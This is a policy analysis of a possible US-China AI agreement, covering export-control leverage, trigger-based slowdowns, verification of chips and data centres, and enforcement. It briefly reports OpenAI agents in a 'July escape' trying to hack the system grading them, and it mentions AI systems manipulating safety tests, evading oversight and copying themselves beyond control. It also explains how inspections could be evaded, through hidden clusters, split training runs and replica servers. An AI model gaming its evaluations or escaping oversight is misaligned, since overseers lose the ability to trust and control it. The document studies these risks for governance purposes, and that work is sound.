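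The United States could restrict China's access to computing power much more tightly than it does now. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced its rules on smuggling and remote chip rental, and stopped licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, its advantage in computing power in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the advantage under these strict controls could be as large as 17 times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, or as small as 5 times if it grows quickly. Under a more transactional American policy, it would be 5 times or 3 times, so strict controls with fast Chinese chipmaking give the same advantage as looser controls with slow chipmaking. The threat of tighter controls is probably strongest in the next year or two, and using it gives China more reason to make its own chips.

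China can also retaliate with its own export restrictions. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and this forced Washington to delay a major expansion of export controls, The Wire China reported. The two governments agreed a one-year truce that autumn. Chu (2026), in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit*, found that Beijing had since added to its tools for economic pressure.

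These episodes damaged the credibility of American threats. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions, even as punishment for Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* wrote that the threat of tariffs also began to lose its force as Trump kept pausing them for 90 days at a time.

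But in November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group calls this the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The meeting went ahead anyway. Beijing now has more reason to believe Washington would tighten controls, although Rhodium still expects fear of retaliation to keep American policy muddled.

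Beijing must also believe that Washington would relent if China agreed. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may slow China down, but they give it no reason to sign. A government that wants a deal has to decide which controls to keep permanently and which it would lift in exchange.

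### Wagman: a pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries can make a pact without trusting each other or sharing values, as long as they agree on what would be a catastrophe. Neither country gains if AI systems copy themselves beyond anyone's control, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

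Wagman proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs indicated that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying is the rational choice.

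In effect, Wagman assumes a prisoner's dilemma and proposes to turn it into a stag hunt. That is more realistic than waiting for trust, and others have suggested similar first steps. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the governments use their September dialogue to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that states usually respond to a new technology with narrow, practical measures first, and almost never begin with comprehensive rules.

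However, two governments could agree on which outcomes would be catastrophic and still fail to reach a deal because each thought the risk was only 5%.

Negotiating when to brake also reopens much of the argument about speed. Some of Wagman's warning signs have arguably appeared already. During the July escape, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system grading them, and Amodei says AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven much faster progress since the summer. Setting the triggers at today's level would require developers to brake at once, while setting them higher would mean the governments were negotiating how much further AI should go.

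The leading country would also usually reach a trigger first. American companies would have to slow down while Chinese companies continued until they reached the same point, so Wagman's triggers work rather like a common ceiling. That should appeal to Beijing because it doesn't lock China into second place, but an American president might see it as letting China catch up.

Some American analysts doubt that China would comply with a deal. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates as low the Chinese government's willingness to make robust AI safety commitments and abide by them. Wagman's design is supposed to work with such a partner, but only if the penalties are large enough and the United States would impose them.

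### The case for keeping an American lead

Anthropic set out the main alternative to an early deal in its May 2026 paper. It argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, and that democracies would then set the rules for AI. Anthropic also argued that a close race is dangerous in itself, because it pressures companies to release models without proper testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate them. It supports talks with China on safety but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

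Chinese developers' safety record gives this argument some support. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. If the less careful side would take over the frontier whenever the more careful side slowed down, a unilateral US slowdown could make a catastrophe more likely as well as end the US lead.

Anyone who accepts the argument also has less reason to want a deal. In the table above, one country racing is as dangerous as two. If a comfortable lead halved the risk, a government that thought a mutual race had a 50% chance of ending in disaster would value racing alone at 75 and slowing together at only 60. It would remain in a prisoner's dilemma despite that risk.

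The American lead may be too short to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the lead Anthropic hopes for might be long enough to use for safety work without China's consent, but on Lifland's view the United States would use up its whole lead and still need a deal.

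A bigger U.S. lead would also make a race look less promising to China, but it would give the United States more to lose from a deal on equal terms. The real challenge, according to the Jewish World Review column, is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety isn't just another name for holding China back. An openly stated U.S. policy of locking in a lead makes that harder.

Lifland would have the United States try talks before coercion. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and signal that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Slowing alone is the worst outcome in all three games, but the United States would lose only part of its lead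 if it could end the pause after a few months.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar move by a single company, which would stop its frontier training and resume if nobody followed. Irving concedes that promising this conditional pause isn't strictly easier for a company than pausing outright, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. The United States would have the same difficulty with China. If Chinese laboratories stopped announcing stronger models, they might have slowed down or might be keeping their progress secret.

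## Whether violations could be detected

The United States would need some way to tell whether China had really slowed down or was running a secret programme, and China would need the same for American laboratories. Verification only has to catch enough violations, soon enough, that neither country expects to gain by cheating.

### Three ways to cheat

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that any stock of chips big enough to violate an agreement must be kept inside a "control regime", where inspectors know the chips' location and can check their use. (A GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models. Barten also co-wrote the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.) Verification therefore has to stop a country that has signed from acquiring new chips without telling inspectors, detect old chips it has kept hidden, and prevent it from carrying out a prohibited training run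 in a data centre it has declared.

Monitoring new chips makes it easier to deal with hidden ones. If every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored building, the number of hidden chips can't grow, and inspectors need to search for them only once, when the agreement starts.

For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an "enforcement breaking point", the size of training run or chip stock below which a control stops working. Preventing escape doesn't seem to have one. Inspectors watch each chip individually, so their checks still work when the forbidden runs get smaller, although they have to watch more people. If they can't work out what a data centre is doing, they can cut its power.

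New chips can still be controlled because so few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

Enough hidden capacity could break an agreement, and small data centres are hard to detect because they look like ordinary buildings. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight earlier proposals and found that they focused mostly on preventing escape.

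### The smallest data centre a search would find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre becomes hard to hide at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning hardware as fast as 10,000 H100 chips, mostly because of the heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which the operator has to remove as heat. At this scale that usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, on a building that might cover only 2,000 square metres. Analysts could look for this combination in satellite images because few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

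A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt cut-off rests on a single piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and anyone searching a whole country would also need to know how often the program mistakes a factory for a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say the result shows that data centres of that size can be detected, but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

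Electricity records are of limited use. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too, and somewhere between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres are above that size. Using the records would also require power companies in the suspected country to hand them over.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state conceals its sites, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They use production figures to get a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted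 for.

An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Its search relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, and a government with something to hide would publish fewer documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Even when Epoch AI has analysed a data centre perfectly, it may not know who is using the chips.

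In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a violator would more likely hide a large training run underground or in a disguised building on land than on the seabed, though they don't put the risk of an undersea site at zero. They considered a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents and found power and cooling manageable. Repairs would be the main problem, because large training runs break down often and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Thermal imaging would probably miss an undersea site once it was running, but the shipyards and cable-laying vessels needed to build it would be fairly conspicuous.

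People may expose a secret site that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues point out in MIRI's draft treaty that a data centre needs researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and air-conditioning technicians. They suggest spot interviews, whistleblower protection, and sting operations against illegal chip dealers, though they expect stings to work mainly against private smugglers rather than states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance a year of exposing it. The chance that at least one person exposes it within a year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Small sites are therefore harder to find through people as well as from space. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a country where everyone fears the same security service.

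Even people who have worked hard on this question disagree. *Additional Research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

### What a hidden cluster could train

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the limit in the agreement. At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, which gives the following training times for clusters of different sizes. (The 16-chip times here are twice those MIRI gives, because MIRI assumes the faster 8-bit arithmetic.)

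| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | about 4 years | about 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days |

MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A country that hid 10,000 chips could break MIRI's limit every 2.3 days, but would need more than three years to train one model on the scale of Grok 4.

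A treaty's legal limit counts operations, but a search for hidden chips finds buildings, and a small building can perform a great many operations if it has long enough. To catch every cluster that could reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to find clusters as small as about 63 H100-equivalents, around 160 times smaller than the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten think a search starts to fail. For a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would only have to find clusters of about 32,000 or larger. They could probably do that if nobody were concealing anything, but 32,000 is well within the range that a determined state might hide.

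Splitting a training run between sites makes searching even less useful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and they expect that developers will be able to train one model across many such clusters. Twenty clusters would have 100,000 chips and could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five months, even if splitting the work made it 30% slower. Each site would be too small for a satellite search to find reliably.

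### Registering chips to close the gap

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than data centres. A register would list every AI chip, its owner and its location, starting at the factory. Inspectors could then ask a company why 63 chips it bought in March were no longer where it said they were, and wouldn't need to identify small data centres in satellite images. Registration is meant to work at any scale, because a chip has a serial number whether it sits in a cluster of 16 or 100,000.

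Detecting violations takes several tools, which are at different stages of development. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long some of them would take to design and introduce if governments responded as urgently as the United States did to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these estimates quick and preliminary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, used published work to rate the readiness of 20 mechanisms, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table puts Ansari's ratings beside the earlier estimates.

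| Means of checking | Estimated time needed (2024) | Readiness (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Could begin immediately | Works today |
| Register of chips and owners | Under a year | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2–4 years | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Secure, tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip | 2–5 years | Needs research and development |

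Inspection is the most mature method, but it is easy to do badly. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers to fool inspectors. It recommends that inspectors check that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to have the chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

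Remote video is cheaper than sending inspectors, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it less effective, partly because AI can now fake live video. They suggest having inspectors control the video link and ask staff to do unpredictable things on camera.

Inspectors could also ask to see chips chosen at random. The owner would have a day or two to send each one to a nearby embassy or similar office, too little time to fetch it from another country. If a country has secretly moved a share *f* of its registered chips and can't return them in time, the chance that *n* requests all miss them is:

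P(no detection) = (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country has registered two million chips and moved 10,000 of them, or 0.5%. If inspectors called in about 600 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching it. That looks practical, since data centres already replace faulty chips, and one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. But if the country had moved only 16 chips, inspectors would have to call in about 340,000, or one in six, for the same chance. Spot checks are therefore impractical at the scale of MIRI's smallest clusters, and inspectors would need to monitor every chip continuously with cameras or electronic checks.

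Using signal delay to check where chips are could provide some of that constant coverage. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip of ten thousandths of a second means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald expect that this could work for export controls in about a year, and that the server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system.

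The American chip industry appears divided over whether chip tracking is feasible. Its trade association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's own work on location checks makes his account plausible.

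The Chip Security Act cleared a House committee in March, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November, Congress was considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one of the options the department could choose. The bill also describes inspections as "periodic" rather than random, so a company might know when to expect them.

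Congress is interested in tracking mainly because of smuggling, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* says happens on a large scale and undermines American export controls. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export checks would also be a good test of methods that a treaty could use later. That seems right, but the methods would have to do more under a treaty. An export check has to show that a chip isn't in China. Under a treaty, many of the chips would be in China legally, and inspectors would need to know which building they were in, so a range of 1,000 kilometres would be too wide. China would also have to accept checks on Huawei's chips, and might not trust servers run by an American company. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their secret keys from a capable government, which is one reason they allowed two to four years for location checks.

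A register would miss any chips that nobody declares. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because its inspections concentrated on declared sites. For a compute agreement, this risk is greatest at the start, when each country declares the chips it already has. Sales records and intelligence would have to reveal any it left out.

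Governments could make that first declaration less important by registering new chips before they agree on a treaty. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the capacity in use a year from now will come from chips that don't exist yet, and about 90% two years from now. Registering chips as they leave the factory would soon cover most of the world's computing power, if Chinese factories took part. Registration wouldn't uncover the million or so chips already unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them in one place, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 12 days. They are probably scattered among many owners, but a state that already had a good share of them could keep a secret programme going until they wore out.

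### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector who has counted every chip still doesn't know whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. But the classifiers achieved this in cooperative settings, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

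Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data freely with one another but allow very little data in and out of the group. That would be enough to send answers to users, which are short pieces of text, but not to share the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during a large training run. This would take fairly small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see anyone's code, but they would need continuing access to the building.

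A more ambitious method would let a country prove what it had computed without revealing its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University in 2025, describe how this could work:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for the code and data, a short string that reveals nothing about them but would no longer match if anyone altered them.
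2. The country later sends the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments and test whether the computation followed the rules.
4. The other country learns the result of the test but never sees the code or the data.

The commitments could come from the AI chips themselves or from separate devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues prefer not to depend on new chip features, because these would take years to design and spread, and neither country could easily confirm that the other hadn't hidden something in them. Separate devices could use older, simpler chips, and a focused effort might produce them in several months.

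*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes such a device in more detail. It would copy the traffic on a cluster's cables with passive optical splitters, which only divide the light, so neither country would have to trust a processor made by the other. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipment that could withstand a determined government would need much more development, and the neutral data centre may be even harder to build. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order" and think building them could take years of collaboration.

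Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast isn't especially optimistic about the technology, since it assumes that developers can split training between sites and that algorithms may improve quickly, but it does assume the political will to do the work. It is also less independent of the other estimates than it may appear, because Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, the 2024 report and MIRI's draft treaty.

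Building counters or locks into the chips themselves would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had them, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to require such features everywhere. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but Nvidia designed these for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat.

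Until better tools exist, inspectors can switch off any chips they can't check and verify that they stay off. This could be acceptable during a short, complete halt to training, at least for chips that existing services didn't need. Plan A, however, would keep most of the world's chips running under a rising ceiling, so switching off every chip that inspectors couldn't check would defeat much of its purpose. Its high ceiling would make hidden clusters less of a threat than they would be under MIRI's ban, but its inspectors would need to understand far more of what happened inside known data centres.

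## Whether an agreement would be enforced and would last

If inspectors catch a country secretly training a forbidden model, other governments still have to decide how to respond, and they may have good reasons to do nothing. Even highly capable inspectors will do little to deter a government that expects no response.

### How likely punishment has to be

Let G be what a country gains by cheating and getting away with it, compared with complying. Let L be what it loses if others catch and punish it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating then brings an expected gain of (1 − p) × G and an expected loss of p × L. It doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when:

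p ≥ G / (G + L)

With a penalty of 40, the required chance of punishment is 20% for a gain of 10 and 80% for a gain of 160. Superintelligence makes the condition harder to meet because the first country to control it might dominate all the others, so the gain could far exceed any penalty they could impose.

The chance of punishment is also lower than the chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations but governments would act on only half of those, the chance of punishment, p, is 45%. A penalty of 40 would then deter only violations that gain the violator less than about 33.

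Punishment also has to come before the cheater has secured the gain from cheating. The formula assumes that a cheater who is caught loses that gain. If the cheater keeps it and only suffers the penalty, p × L has to be at least G to deter cheating, so a penalty of 40 can't deter a state that would gain 160, even if punishment is certain.

What makes the problem more manageable is that the prize may be worth less than it looks. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builder along with everyone else. Suppose that a controllable superintelligence is worth 160 to the cheater and an uncontrollable one costs it 160. With a penalty of 40, the required chance of punishment falls quickly as the cheater becomes more worried:

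| Cheater's estimate of the risk of losing control | G | Chance of punishment needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 160 | 80% |
| 25% | 80 | 67% |
| 40% | 32 | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | None |

An agreement would last only if both governments kept believing in the danger from AI, and a successful treaty might undermine that belief. It would give safety researchers more time, and a government whose scientists thought they had solved the problem would expect to gain much more by breaking the agreement. Suspicion also makes cheating more tempting because, as Forethought notes, a government that fears a secret project elsewhere has a reason to start its own first.

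The AI 2040 team thinks a secret project would usually fail. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone speaking for the team gave such a project around a 10% chance of reaching AI better than the top human experts before 2040. Even a well-prepared cheater would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

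If 10% of attempts to cheat succeeded and the other 90% all led to a penalty of 40, cheating would be worthwhile only for a prize above 360. But some projects would fail for lack of chips without anyone noticing. If governments punished half of all attempts and another 40% failed undetected, a prize above 200 would be enough.

### Which penalties governments would carry out

Scher describes a range of penalties, from extra inspections through sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes to destroying AI infrastructure as a last resort. Extra inspections are the most credible threat, because the countries imposing them give up almost nothing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied heavily on them. They make further violations more likely to be caught but do little to punish the original one, and a country with something to hide could refuse them.

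Cutting off a cheater's supply of new chips would do more harm. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so Beijing has reason to take the threat seriously, although Forethought points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied Washington to lift controls on its chips. China could use the same threat less effectively, since it doesn't control the factories that supply American companies. It could restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025, but it would have to expect retaliation.

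An embargo is also slow to take effect, because a country that cheats keeps the chips it already has. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, before a shortage mattered much. The longer-term effect depends on whether the treaty lets other countries add computing capacity. If the rest of the world's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a country with 10% of the total would have about 3% after a year without new chips. If the treaty froze everyone's capacity, an embargo would not shrink the country's share, so the threat of one would be a weaker deterrent.

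Sanctions work best against smaller countries. Scher cites the UN Security Council's measures against North Korea, which every member state is supposed to apply, though some have violated them. The Council could not impose such measures on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. The two countries would have to sanction each other directly, and fear of retaliation already makes the US government hesitate over ordinary export controls.

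If material penalties are weak, the main deterrent to cheating may be the damage to a country's reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes this to see how an agreement would fare in unfavourable conditions. Reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with the countries it has cheated. Finke is unsure whether a country with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with countries that lacked it, so reputation might not deter the cheating that the treaty is meant to prevent.

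Scher's precedents for destruction are both from Iran: the Stuxnet cyberattack, which wrecked uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and the American and Israeli airstrikes of 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an American president who ordered a missile strike on a data centre in China would risk nuclear war to stop a training run whose danger experts might still dispute. Covert sabotage is more plausible because the attacker can deny it and the victim can pretend not to notice, but it might only delay the project.

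If the chance of punishment is 50%, the penalty has to be as large as the gain from cheating unpunished, so a bigger prize calls for a bigger penalty. But the penalties big enough to deter a race for superintelligence would also do the most damage to whoever imposed them, so threats of harsher penalties tend to be less believable. The United States and China could probably enforce an agreement against most other countries, but enforcing it against each other is much harder.

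### A switch in the rival's hands

Plan A tries to solve this by giving each government a way to disable the other's computing power. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the targets would be the data centres built since the deal, so that if it broke down, the two countries would return to roughly the balance they had before. He argues that putting these data centres in third countries should let a rival destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

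Forethought's main doubt is whether China would destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would stop China from enforcing the deal, because it would lose its own data centres in return. That loss would be immediate and certain, while the danger from the American violation might still be in dispute.

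The damage would have to extend well beyond data centres. A cheater with its chip factories intact could soon replace them, and in the scenario robots could quickly rebuild the factories too. A thorough response would therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy.

It would also weaken China relative to the United States. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so 80% of the stored chips are American and 8% are Chinese. If both countries destroyed everything they could reach, China would go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

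The response also has to be fast. Plan A most needs to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. Forethought estimates that the scenario's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If every tenfold increase made it only three times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's guess, it would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Under either estimate, a government that spent a week debating the evidence might be too late. The cheater could also have copied its new model to another site before losing its data centres, or have secretly disabled the mechanism for shutting them down.

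One fix Forethought suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy both countries' economies. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen agreement on keeping humans in charge of military AI.

A government could also threaten to use the switch for reasons unrelated to the treaty, such as a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. If one economy depended less on AI than the other, its leaders might even expect to gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that, by the scenario's own figures, the United States would have a much larger share of what was left. Even an honest government might misuse the switch, because a violation would be much harder to recognise than a missile launch.

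Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres tempt governments to strike first. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's weapons can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A data centre in Mongolia wouldn't give a government that ability, so a government that expected to lose it might seize it, sabotage its rival's data centre or act on a false alarm.

A weaker switch might be more useful. A government could use the encrypted signals that keep the chips running to stop a tenth of its rival's chips for a week, then start them again. This would harm both sides much less, so they would be more likely to do it, and a mistake could be reversed. It might deter small violations, but it wouldn't deter a government that thought it was weeks from superintelligence.

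### How cheaper training wears down the limit

As better algorithms make training cheaper, a fixed limit protects the world less each year even if nobody breaks the agreement, and hidden chips become more dangerous. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the enforcement breaking point for a search, can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes ten times as much today, and that the compute needed falls threefold a year. The time until the hidden chips could produce it is:

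log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

MIRI suspects that the threefold rate, a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, is too low, so the wait would probably be shorter than two years. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the wait would be one year. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would have to wait before a year's training could match GPT-6 Astra, assuming Astra's run used 10^27 FLOP.

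| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year | Wait if needs fall 3-fold a year | Wait if needs fall 10-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 years | 3.6 years |

The real waits could be longer under a treaty. Researchers test new methods on large numbers of chips, so with fewer large experiments they would probably find fewer improvements. Some improvements also help only very large training runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% are of this kind. If so, a small hidden cluster would benefit much less than the table implies. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the project's team calculated that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than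 a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, assuming Plan A's restrictions on new algorithms.

Nobody knows how little training compute superintelligence could require. A reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 could supply in little more than a day. If so, no limit on training compute could prevent someone from building superintelligence.

One remedy is to keep lowering the limit, which MIRI's draft allows. At a threefold reduction each year, the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would have to start at about 10^23 FLOP after two years and 10^22 after a little over four. The smallest cluster that owners must register, now 16 H100s, would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Inspectors would soon be dealing with hobbyists and gaming computers, which MIRI chose its numbers to avoid. Governments would also have to agree to each reduction,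 and they might have found even the original limit hard to accept.

Restricting research deals with the cause more directly. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could limit a monitored training run to algorithms that existed before the agreement. Scher would also ban the research itself, and calls this "only a little crazy" because governments already forbid some research, such as work on biological weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act goes further, treating certain nuclear ideas as secret from the moment someone has them. The main case on whether this secrecy rule is constitutional never got beyond a district court, so a broad ban on AI research could spend years in litigation.

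Scher calls checking compliance with such a ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors could interview researchers or work inside companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They might have to track only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, or perhaps 100,000 people if they included hardware firms and others. That seems manageable while people do most of the research. Once AI systems do it, inspectors would have to find out what every capable model was working on.

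In a comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a team member considered covert projects much more worrying if the deal began when AI was already speeding up its own development. That concern is a strong reason to start the deal early.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to secrecy. Companies could invent new algorithms but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Publication would let outsiders check what the companies are doing. It would also give any future cheater a collection of forbidden methods, which, as Forethought points out, the cheater could start using all at once.

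In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person wanted researchers to hold security clearances and face criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Someone from the project replied that such rules would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them given enough political will. Another commenter asked what would happen if both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that they could run it in secret. Each would have to refrain voluntarily, knowing that the other could cheat undetected. That would take a much stronger belief in the danger than signing the agreement did.

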